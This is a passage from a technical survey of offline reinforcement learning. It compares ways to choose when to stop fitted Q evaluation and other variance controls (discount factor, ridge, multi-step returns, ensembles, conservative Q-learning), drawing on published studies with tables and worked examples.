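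Zitovsky and colleagues first compared the method with held-out squared TD error on two problems. Both worked well on bicycle balancing, which has little noise. Squared TD error did much worse on a mobile-health problem with 30 episodes of 25 steps and much more noise, as the identity predicts. Importance sampling did better on the mobile-health problem than on bicycle balancing, where rewards usually arrive only after about 100 steps and it gave almost every policy an estimate of zero.

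The larger test used Atari games, with 10 million training transitions per dataset. Two versions of Q-learning each ran for 50 rounds of 640,000 gradient steps, with a checkpoint saved after every round, so each dataset had 100 candidates. The table shows the average return of each method's top five choices, scaled so that the worst five candidates score 0 and the best five score 100.

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
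|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
| Held-out squared TD error | 87 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| Importance sampling | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |
| FQE | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |

The figures for FQE come from one dataset per game, and those for the other methods come from three. Zitovsky and colleagues also used each method to choose when to stop training the better of the two versions. The corrected error and FQE did at least as well as training to the end on all four games the team plotted, while squared TD error and importance sampling did not.

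The method did less well when the only candidates were the shallower networks, which had high Bellman errors at every checkpoint, and it chose critics much worse than the best available. All of these results measure the greedy policy's return, so they don't show how accurate the chosen critic's values are.

The main overfitting concern is that the second network trains on the same records as the candidates. In the one-state problem, the second regression would return $\bar r + \gamma Q_K$, using the same average reward $\bar r$ that produced $Q_K$. The corrected error would be $\bar r^2\gamma^{2K}$, which falls with every iteration. The rule would always recommend running to convergence, because the candidate and the second regression share the chance error in $\bar r$.

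Zitovsky and colleagues also tried fitting the second network on separate data, with half as many records as the original training set. The network then predicted held-out targets less accurately. They conclude that the benefit of more data outweighs the bias from sharing it. That is plausible with 10 million transitions, but they compared only the second network's accuracy, not the stopping decisions that follow from it.

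Separate data do solve the problem in principle. If the check in the one-state problem uses $n'$ new rewards, the expected squared Bellman error is

$$r^2\gamma^{2K} + \frac{s^2}{n}(1-\gamma^K)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n'}.$$

The first two terms are $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the mean squared error of the value estimate, and the third doesn't depend on $K$. On average, the check is therefore lowest at the iteration that minimizes this error. But the analyst has only one held-out sample, and its noise affects the choice.

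Suppose there are 200 records, with $r = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ as before. Fitting on 100 and using the other 100 to choose $K$ gives a mean squared error of about 55. Running to convergence on all 200 gives 50. If the best $K$ for 200 records were known, stopping there would give 33. Validation finds a reasonable stopping point here, but using the held-out records in the fit would have reduced the error slightly more.

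### FQE as the judge of checkpoints

When the candidates are policies, the analyst can estimate the value of each one and keep the policy with the highest estimate. The critic used to train a policy gives unreliable estimates of that policy's value, because training favors actions that the critic overestimates. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) instead use FQE to train a new critic for each policy, then rank the policies by their new critics' average value estimates at the initial states.

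They trained 256 policies per task on simulated control problems, including robot-arm tasks and a humanoid controlled from camera images alone. The policies came from three algorithms and differed in network size, learning rate and number of training steps, from 50,000 up in increments of 25,000. Two of the algorithms kept the policy near the recorded actions to some degree, and the third did not.

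The training critics overestimated the value of nearly every policy, and the unconstrained algorithm's critics overestimated by the most. On the humanoid tasks, that algorithm looked the best by the training critics' values but was actually the worst. The new critics overestimated much less, although they used the same dataset.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' control experiment did not establish whether new data or new parameters had removed the upward bias. Paine and colleagues removed much of the bias by retraining on the old data alone. The tasks and algorithms differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the bias is specific to the critic that the policy optimised against.

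Paine and colleagues also tried ranking policies by average TD error, which clearly did worse than ranking them by the value at the initial states. Tang and Wiens also found FQE useful in their sepsis simulator, where it ranked policies better than the other estimators they compared but required a lot of computation. They suggest first discarding weak candidates with an estimator that needs less computation.

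When FQE is used only to rank policies, it can tolerate errors that all the policies share. If it stops early and misses 10% of every policy's value, the order stays the same, but the order can change when policies earn their rewards at different times. Suppose one policy earns 1 an hour from the start, and another earns nothing for ten hours and then 4 an hour. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are worth 10 and 13.9. FQE with exact regressions ranks the first policy higher through iteration 19 and the second higher after that.

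FQE therefore has its own stopping time, as well as a function class and a learning rate. Zitovsky and colleagues show how much such settings can matter. On one bicycle dataset, the three policies FQE ranked highest had an average standardised value of 0.878 with one set of random forest options and 0.239 with another. On one mobile-health dataset, the average fell from 0.984 to 0 when they added a strong ridge penalty. In three of these four cases, the top-ranked policy was trained with the same settings as the FQE run used to evaluate it.

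The Atari results are similar. FQE usually ranked shallow critics above deep ones, although deep networks produced the best policies on three of the games. FQE itself used a shallow network. FQE may therefore be more useful for deciding when to stop a run than for choosing between two runs that were built differently.

An analyst also cannot decide when to stop FQE by waiting for its estimate to stop changing, because an unstable run can look converged before it diverges.

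### Comparing critics with each other

A second estimator used to tune FQE may have settings that also need tuning. *A Theoretical Framework of Almost Hyperparameter-Free Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Miyaguchi, 2022) addresses this problem by defining what counts as a near-optimal choice without introducing new settings. It derives four selection methods that differ in computing time and in how fast they improve with more data.

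*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that several runs have each produced a candidate Q-function for the same target policy, and tests each candidate against the others. It builds on BVFT, which compares two candidates at a time by grouping state-action pairs that have similar values under both candidates. The paper's own method, LSTD-Tournament, replaces the groups with a linear model.

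To compare $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, treat their two values as the features of each state-action pair. If one candidate is the true Q-function, a linear function of these features represents it exactly, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). This is all that LSTD needs, apart from a unique solution. The method checks which pair of weights comes closer to solving the LSTD equation. With $m$ candidates, the comparisons combine into one score for each:

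$$L(Q_i) = \max_{k\le m}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

The analyst replaces the expectation with an average over held-out records and chooses the candidate with the lowest score. The TD error is not squared, so the noise in next states averages out. In the coin-toss example, the correct critic's TD error averages zero at every state-action pair, so its score is 0. The flattened critic's TD error averages −2 at the winning state and +2 at the losing state. Weighting these errors by the correct critic's values of 10 and 0, and by each state's one-quarter share of the records, gives a score of 5.

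Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the policy's value is at most

$$\max_{i\neq i^*}\ \frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $i^*$ is the correct candidate, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, and $\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})$ measures how well the data separate candidate $i$ from the correct one. Halving the error takes 4 times as many records, compared with 16 times in the guarantee for BVFT. BVFT also requires choosing how finely to group the pairs, which the linear version does not.

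The theorem assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that the held-out data played no part in training. Checkpoints of a single FQE run fit these assumptions badly, since none of them is exactly right. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same function, so the two features are almost proportional and $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero. In the one-state problem the features are exactly proportional, and the bound is infinite. Using the difference $Q_j - Q_i$, rescaled to a standard size, as one of the features helps numerically, and Liu and colleagues do this in their main experiments.

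Those experiments, on the Hopper robot, had promising results. However, Liu and colleagues obtained the candidates by computing the policy's Q-function in altered versions of the simulator, not from training runs. They did so partly because FQE was unstable and, in their preliminary runs, often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning. The experiments therefore test whether the method can select the right model of the world, not whether it can select the right time to stop training.

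### Stopping without a held-out split

Every rule that holds out data evaluates a critic trained on fewer records than the final one. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, avoid this problem in a simpler setting, where each episode has a single decision. The logging policy (their term for the behaviour policy) picks an action given a context $x$, and a reward follows. There is no next state, so one regression per action, with fixed targets, is enough. The question is how many gradient steps each regression should take.

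Training error can't show when to stop, because each record pulls its own prediction towards its own reward. Suppose every reward equals $c$, contexts have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and a linear model starts at zero. After one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $N$ records, the prediction for a context $x$ is $\eta c\, x^\top\bar X$, where $\bar X$ is the average recorded context. This prediction averages zero over new contexts. For record $i$, however, it includes the term $\eta c\|X_i\|^2/N$, which is the record's effect on its own prediction. Since $\|X_i\|^2$ is close to $d$, this term is about $\eta c\,d/N$. It is negligible when $N$ is much larger than $d$, but stays near $\eta c$ when the two are equal, however large they become.

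The Onsager correction, which comes from statistical physics, subtracts this effect. In the example it takes away exactly $\eta c\,d/N$. For a neural network, the correction at step $t$ is a weighted sum of the record's own contributions to all earlier gradients, and the weights come from the training run itself. The stopping criterion for action $a$ is then

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_a^{(t)} = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} \frac{\nu(a\mid X_i)}{\mu(a)}\,\big(R_i - \hat g_{a,t}(X_i)\big)^2,$$

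where $N_a$ is the number of records of action $a$, $\hat g_{a,t}$ is the corrected prediction, $\nu$ is the target policy and $\mu$ is the logging policy. The ratio gives more weight to contexts in which the target policy would choose the action. The analyst keeps the step with the lowest value.

The proof requires strong assumptions:

- The contexts are Gaussian with independent coordinates.
- The logging probabilities are known, don't depend on the context and are positive for every action.
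- The mean reward of each action depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates.
- The target policy depends on a fixed number of such sums.
- The numbers of records and coordinates grow in proportion, while the network's size and the set of candidate steps stay fixed.

Under these conditions, Jain and colleagues prove that the criterion converges to the true prediction error on new data, at all candidate steps at once. The gap between the selected model's error and the best candidate's therefore shrinks to zero. A doubly robust estimate adds the importance-weighted average of the residuals to the reward model's predicted value. Jain and colleagues also prove that a corrected version converges to the policy's true value even if the reward model never becomes accurate. Without the correction, the estimate can be wrong in the limit after a single gradient step.

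In simulations with two actions, twice as many records as coordinates, and 200 datasets per setting, training error kept falling in the later steps while the error on new data rose. The corrected criterion rose with it. With 2,048 coordinates, the steps it selected gave a prediction error 0.0025 above the best available, compared with 0.0082 for ten-fold cross-validation and about 0.59 for training error. The criterion also did better than cross-validation when the contexts followed either of two non-Gaussian distributions.

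Jain and colleagues also split the error of the value estimates into bias and variance over the 200 datasets, which the studies of neural-network critics did not do. All figures in the table are multiplied by the number of records. The cross-fitted estimate uses the corrected criterion to decide when to stop, but it is always computed on records that its models were not trained on. Importance sampling uses no reward model.

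| Coordinates | Corrected estimate: squared bias | Corrected estimate: variance | Cross-fitted: squared bias | Cross-fitted: variance | Importance sampling: squared bias | Importance sampling: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0001 | 1.352 | 0.0013 | 1.398 | 0.0011 | 1.364 |
| 256 | 0.0006 | 1.491 | 0.0003 | 1.625 | 0.0009 | 1.667 |
| 512 | 0.0005 | 1.473 | 0.0001 | 1.508 | 0.0094 | 1.665 |
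| 1,024 | 0.0016 | 1.646 | 0.0036 | 1.654 | 0.0143 | 1.723 |
| 2,048 | 0.0013 | 1.372 | 0.0005 | 1.407 | 0.0019 | 1.590 |

Variance makes up more than 99% of the error in every case. The corrected estimate has the lowest total error at every size, but its lead over the cross-fitted estimate is statistically clear only with 256 coordinates. Its lead over importance sampling is statistically clear with 256, 512 and 2,048 coordinates.

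Better prediction did not always clearly improve the value estimate. Within cross-fitting, the corrected criterion lowered the models' prediction error by 42% with 128 coordinates and by 19% with 2,048, compared with choosing the step on an inner held-out split. The value estimate's error was also lower at every size, but the difference was statistically clear only with 2,048. A doubly robust estimate with known logging probabilities is correct on average for any reward model fitted on other data, so a better model can only reduce the variance, and it cannot remove the part that comes from reward noise and variation between contexts.

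Extending the criterion to FQE would require several new results. In FQE, a record affects its own prediction in two ways, through the current regression and through the targets, which come from earlier regressions on the same records. A correction would have to account for both effects across all $K$ iterations, as well as effects between records, because the next state of one transition is usually the starting state of another. Using fresh records for each regression would make the targets independent of the records being fitted, but it would require the data splitting that the method avoids.

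The noise term would need separate treatment. With one decision per episode, the noise in the rewards is the same for every model, so the step with the lowest squared error on new data also has the most accurate model. In FQE, the noise depends on the critic, so choosing the critic with the lowest squared TD error on new data would favor the flattened critic in the coin-toss example, even if that error were estimated perfectly. The correction for reused data would therefore have to be combined with one for double sampling, such as the extra regression of Zitovsky and colleagues.

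The weights would also change. Behaviour policies in sequential problems usually depend on the state, and Jain and colleagues call context-dependent logging an important next step even for single decisions. Over many steps, the analyst would have to replace the ratio of action probabilities with a ratio of how often the two policies reach each state-action pair. That ratio is unknown even when the behaviour policy is known, so the analyst would have to estimate it from the same records.

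## What can be adjusted instead of the stopping time?

Early stopping lowers variance by leaving the estimate between its starting point and its converged value. Other settings can move a fully converged estimate toward the starting point by the same amount. In the one-state problem with $\gamma = 0.99$, a true mean reward of 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and 100 records, the converged estimate is $100\,\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward. Stopping after 69 iterations gives about $50\,\bar r$, which lowers the mean squared error from 100 to 50.

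Running to convergence with a discount factor of 0.98 gives the same estimate, because $\bar r/(1-0.98) = 50\,\bar r$. So does a ridge penalty, which adds $\rho Q^2$ to the average squared error in every regression. Each regression then returns its target divided by $1+\rho$, and the iterations converge to

$$Q = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ this is again $50\,\bar r$. The squared bias and the variance are both 25 in all three cases. Each regression shrinks its target by only 1%, but the shrinkage compounds, as it does with unfinished regressions.

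The analyst still has to decide how far to shrink the estimate. With 10,000 records, the best discount factor is 0.9899 instead of 0.98, and finding it requires knowing the true mean reward, as finding the best $K$ did. Early stopping pulls the estimate towards its starting point, $Q_0$, while a lower discount factor or a ridge penalty pulls it towards zero regardless of $Q_0$.

### Several states

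Suppose 10,000 records come from two states, each of which always leads back to itself. The common state has 9,900 records and the rare one has 100. Rewards in both states have the same mean and noise as before, and the ridge penalty is $\rho$ times the sum of the squared table entries.

| Control | Squared error, common state | Squared error, rare state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 100 |
| Stop after 69 iterations | 25.2 | 50 |
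| Discount factor 0.98 | 25.3 | 50 |
| Ridge penalty 0.0001 | 1.00 | 50 |

Early stopping and the lower discount halve both values, although the common state had almost no variance to remove. The ridge penalty barely changes the common state's value. The average squared error weights each entry by its share of the records, so a fixed penalty shrinks entries with few records more.

The penalty helps only if the rare state's true value is close to zero. If the state's mean reward were 1 instead of 0.1, its true value would be 100, and the same penalty would raise the squared error from 100 to 2,525. How strongly the penalty shrinks the estimate depends on the number of records, not on the true value.

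Early stopping and a lower discount factor also differ when rewards arrive late. A reward 100 steps away should have a weight of $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. Stopping after 69 iterations gives it a weight of zero, while lowering the discount factor to 0.98 gives it a weight of 0.13.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that learning with a lower discount $\gamma$ instead of the true discount $\gamma_e$ produces the same updates as keeping $\gamma_e$ while multiplying all rewards by $\gamma_e/\gamma$, adjusting the step size and penalising the squared values that the critic predicts on the data. For a plain squared error, the weight of this penalty is $(\gamma_e-\gamma)/\gamma$. The proof covers LSTD and expected SARSA, which, like FQE, averages its targets over the target policy's actions.

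Ridge penalises parameters instead of predictions. The two penalties match only if the features are uncorrelated in the data and have the same average size, which for a table means every state is equally common. Amit and colleagues point out that the penalty on predictions is small for rarely visited states. In a table, the squared error for those states is small in the same proportion, so the lower discount shrinks both states' values equally in the example. A state with no records gets no penalty and keeps its initial value.

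One experiment compared the two controls by evaluating a random policy on 1,000 randomly generated 4-by-4 grid worlds, using trajectories collected by the same policy. With little data, both controls reduced the error by similar amounts. In a further test with 400 separate transitions, both helped less when the transitions were concentrated in a few states, because the problem was poor coverage and a penalty can't supply missing data.

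Both controls can also stop FQE from diverging. In the linear example with features 1 and 2 and a multiplier of 1.8, a ridge penalty above 0.8 brings the multiplier below 1. However, the same penalty would reduce the estimate in the one-state problem by almost 99%. Ridge is also unreliable, since FQE still failed badly in several of Wang and colleagues' tests on pre-trained features, even with a penalty chosen in hindsight.

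### A lower discount factor

The classic argument for a lower discount concerns the choice of a policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, estimate a model of the environment from data, find the best policy in that model with discount $\gamma$, and judge it in the true environment with discount $\gamma_e$. With $n$ samples of every state-action pair and known rewards of at most $R$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

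$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}\,R + \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal under some transition probabilities. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the first term from 0 to $50R$ and cuts the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the second term from 10,000 to 2,500.

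Lowering the discount may also shrink the set of policies that can be optimal. At $\gamma = 0$ only one policy can be optimal, barring ties, because only the immediate reward counts. With 10 states, 2 actions and a discount close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the discount as a control on model complexity, like the number of coefficients in a regression. In 1,000 random problems of this size, the loss in the estimated model fell steadily as the discount rose, while the loss in the true environment fell and then rose. With more data, the loss in the true environment was lowest at a higher discount.

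This complexity argument doesn't apply directly to FQE, because FQE doesn't choose a policy. A lower discount may be safer for choosing a policy than for estimating a value. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for finding the best policy, lowering the discount from $\gamma$ to $\gamma_l$ is equivalent to replacing the estimated transitions with uniformly random ones a fraction $(\gamma-\gamma_l)/\gamma$ of the time. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.98 is equivalent to replacing them about 1% of the time.

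The equivalence holds because adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action is best, but the constant matters in evaluation. Mixing in random transitions pulls each state's value towards the average over states, while a lower discount pulls it towards zero. With a single state, mixing changes nothing, so the estimate stays at $100\,\bar r$.

Lowering the discount factor can also rank policies in the wrong order. Of the two policies that earn 1 an hour from the start and 4 an hour after a ten-hour wait, the second is better at $\gamma = 0.9$, but any discount factor below about 0.87 ranks the first higher. If the "rewards" are costs, as in the braking limits of Le and colleagues, a lower discount factor underestimates the policy's total cost.

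*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extends the two-term bound to an offline method that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. Its sampling term also grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient, so datasets that are small or have poor coverage favour a lower discount factor. The paper tests this on 50 trajectories from a partly trained policy, plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives normalised scores for TD3+BC, averaged over three runs.

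| Robot | Random fragments added | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower discount factor prevented two runs from collapsing but reduced performance on clean Walker2d data by 10 points. In a separate test, the best discount factor increased with the number of good trajectories.

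The scores don't show whether the critic's values became more accurate, and lower sampling variance is probably not the whole explanation. The error that can build up over repeated Bellman iterations is five times smaller at a discount of 0.95 than at 0.99, so a lower discount also limits how far an overrated action that is missing from the data can inflate the values of other states. Hu and colleagues call the discount a coarse control because one number affects all state-action pairs, including those the data cover well.

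### Multi-step returns

Targets that add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate shorten the chain of estimates. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with errors of 0.1 that all have the same sign, 64-step targets would cut the total error from 100 to about 1.6. These targets leave the converged estimate in the one-state problem essentially unchanged rather than shrinking it.

Longer targets are a problem for FQE because the behaviour policy chose the later actions in each recorded stretch. Suppose the machine's operator ran it half the time at random, and we want the value of always running it, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Five-step targets converge to 6.2, however large the dataset, because the machine was off for half of the later hours. Importance weights remove this bias, but they discard 15 of every 16 stretches and multiply the remaining one by 16. Under poor coverage,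 longer targets either add variance or move the estimate from the target policy's value towards the behaviour policy's.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* reports the largest test of longer targets, using four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions each, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on one that involves moving eight cubes. Networks with 591 million parameters did not fix this. Value ensembles, regularisation and different numbers of gradient steps did not consistently bring a substantial improvement either. Longer targets substantially improved how performance scaled with data.

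With a billion transitions, sampling variance is unlikely to have been the main limitation, so the gain probably comes from less accumulated bias. The experiments used data chosen for good coverage and measured success rates instead of value errors. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can also destroy the information needed to identify the best policy, but does not establish for which tasks and datasets it is safe.

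We can also split a value by horizon and use a different target length for each part. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, learn the value at a low discount and then the differences between the values at successively higher discounts. In the one-state problem, the value at a discount of 0.98 is $50\,\bar r$ and raising the discount to 0.99 adds another $50\,\bar r$, so lowering it back to 0.98 discards the second part.

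Romoff and colleagues prove that with linear functions, equal step sizes and matching target lengths, the parts add up to exactly the ordinary estimate, so the split alone gives no benefit. Using shorter targets for some parts can reduce variance but may add bias. Romoff and colleagues' experiments were online, so they do not show how much this would help on a fixed dataset.

*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* measures bias and variance for evaluation on fixed datasets. Its method looks for a value function whose Bellman errors average to zero under many weightings of the states. It mixes the one-step error with a two-step error, using importance weights for the recorded actions. The table shows the result for a simulated robot arm opening a door, over 100 independently generated datasets of about 5,000 transitions each.

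| Weight on the two-step error | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0460 | 0.0380 | 0.0836 |
| 0.25 | 0.0423 | 0.0399 | 0.0818 |
| 0.5 | 0.0401 | 0.0421 | 0.0818 |
| 0.75 | 0.0389 | 0.0441 | 0.0825 |
| 1 | 0.0382 | 0.0458 | 0.0836 |

Bias fell and variance rose, as expected, but the changes nearly cancelled. The lowest and highest errors differed by 0.002, while each had a standard error of about 0.008. Mixing helped more clearly in a faucet task, where a weight of 0.25 reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.119. In the simplest environment, a small simulated problem with nearly linear dynamics, increasing the weight from 0 to 1 raised the error from 0.14 to 0.83.

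FQE had a lower error than this method in that simplest environment (0.018 against 0.144) but a higher one in the other five. On the door task, FQE's error was 0.695. The mixing can't account for most of that gap, because this method reached 0.084 with one-step errors alone. FQE also trained on only about half of each dataset, while this method used the remaining half to learn its weightings. The paper doesn't split FQE's error into bias and variance, so we can't tell whether FQE was too noisy or systematically wrong.

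Choosing the weight from offline data worked poorly. Depending on the environment, one validation rule found the best of the five weights in 39% to 65% of the repetitions, and a second rule found it in 3% to 39%. In the simplest environment, the second rule had an average error of 0.82, whereas ignoring the two-step error would have given 0.15.

### Several critics

Averaging the predictions of several models is a standard way to reduce variance in supervised learning, but averaging critics trained on the same fixed dataset reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in training. If randomness in training and the data each contribute a variance of 1, a single critic has a variance of 2 and an average of ten has 1.1. Adding more critics cannot bring the variance below the 1 that comes from the data.

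In the one-state problem, every critic in the ensemble converges to the same $100\,\bar r$, so their average has the same error of 100 as each member. Training each critic on a resampled dataset makes the critics differ, but their average is still close to $100\,\bar r$. Such an ensemble can indicate how uncertain the estimate is, but it does not reduce that uncertainty.

Offline methods often use the disagreement as a warning instead. For example, in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes treatments and a critic with two outputs chooses among them, favoring treatments on which the two outputs roughly agree. However, agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates for unrecorded actions are accurate, because similar networks trained on the same records may err in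 the same direction when they extrapolate.

SAC-N, an ensemble version of soft actor-critic, uses the lowest of $N$ estimates in its targets. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below. This deliberate bias is largest where the critics disagree most. It discourages a policy from choosing uncertain actions, but in FQE it would only lower the estimate.

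Even 50 critics may not be enough. Hu and colleagues tested SAC-N with that many on expert data for a simulated robot hand. On a pen-manipulation task, SAC-N scored 3.6 with a discount of 0.99 and 97.1 with 0.95. On a door-opening task, it scored 2.2 with 0.99 and 106.4 with 0.9. On an object-relocation task, it scored below 1 with either discount.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse their method for evaluating a fixed policy as well as for improving one, which makes it directly comparable with FQE. In a table, with the conservative penalty aimed at the target policy's own actions, each iteration computes

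$$Q_k(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $y(s,a)$ is the average target, $\hat\beta$ gives the recorded frequencies of the actions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty.

In the machine example, the true value of always running it is 10. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty lowers the average estimate to 9.94 if the machine was run in 90% of the records, and to 5.5 if it was run in only 10%. With 250 records, the standard error of plain FQE would be about 0.67 in the first case and 2 in the second. The poorer coverage therefore triples the standard error but makes the penalty 81 times as large.

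The penalty in this formula depends on how often each action occurs, not on the recorded rewards. So for given action counts, conservative Q-learning in a table, unlike ridge, doesn't reduce the variance due to reward noise. It adds a downward bias, which makes a noisy estimate less likely to be too high. In the one-state problem, the behaviour policy and the target policy are the same, so the penalty is zero and the error stays at 100.

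Knowing the direction of the error helps when improving a policy, because an overrated action does harm only if the policy moves towards it. Kumar and colleagues report final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many benchmarks. An estimate that is too low by an amount depending on $\alpha$ is less useful to an analyst who wants an accurate value.

If $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, the estimated value is provably at or below the true value in every recorded state, with high probability. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records per state. It grows without limit as the target policy approaches the recorded behaviour, because the penalty then vanishes while the noise remains.

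A weight that is too small leaves overestimates for the policy to exploit, while one that is too large makes the critic underfit. The penalty then outweighs differences in reward, and the policy goes back to imitating the records. Since the necessary weight falls as the dataset grows, a weight tuned on a small dataset is too strong for a larger one. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.05 and the machine running in a tenth of the records, the estimate remains near 5.5 even with a million records.
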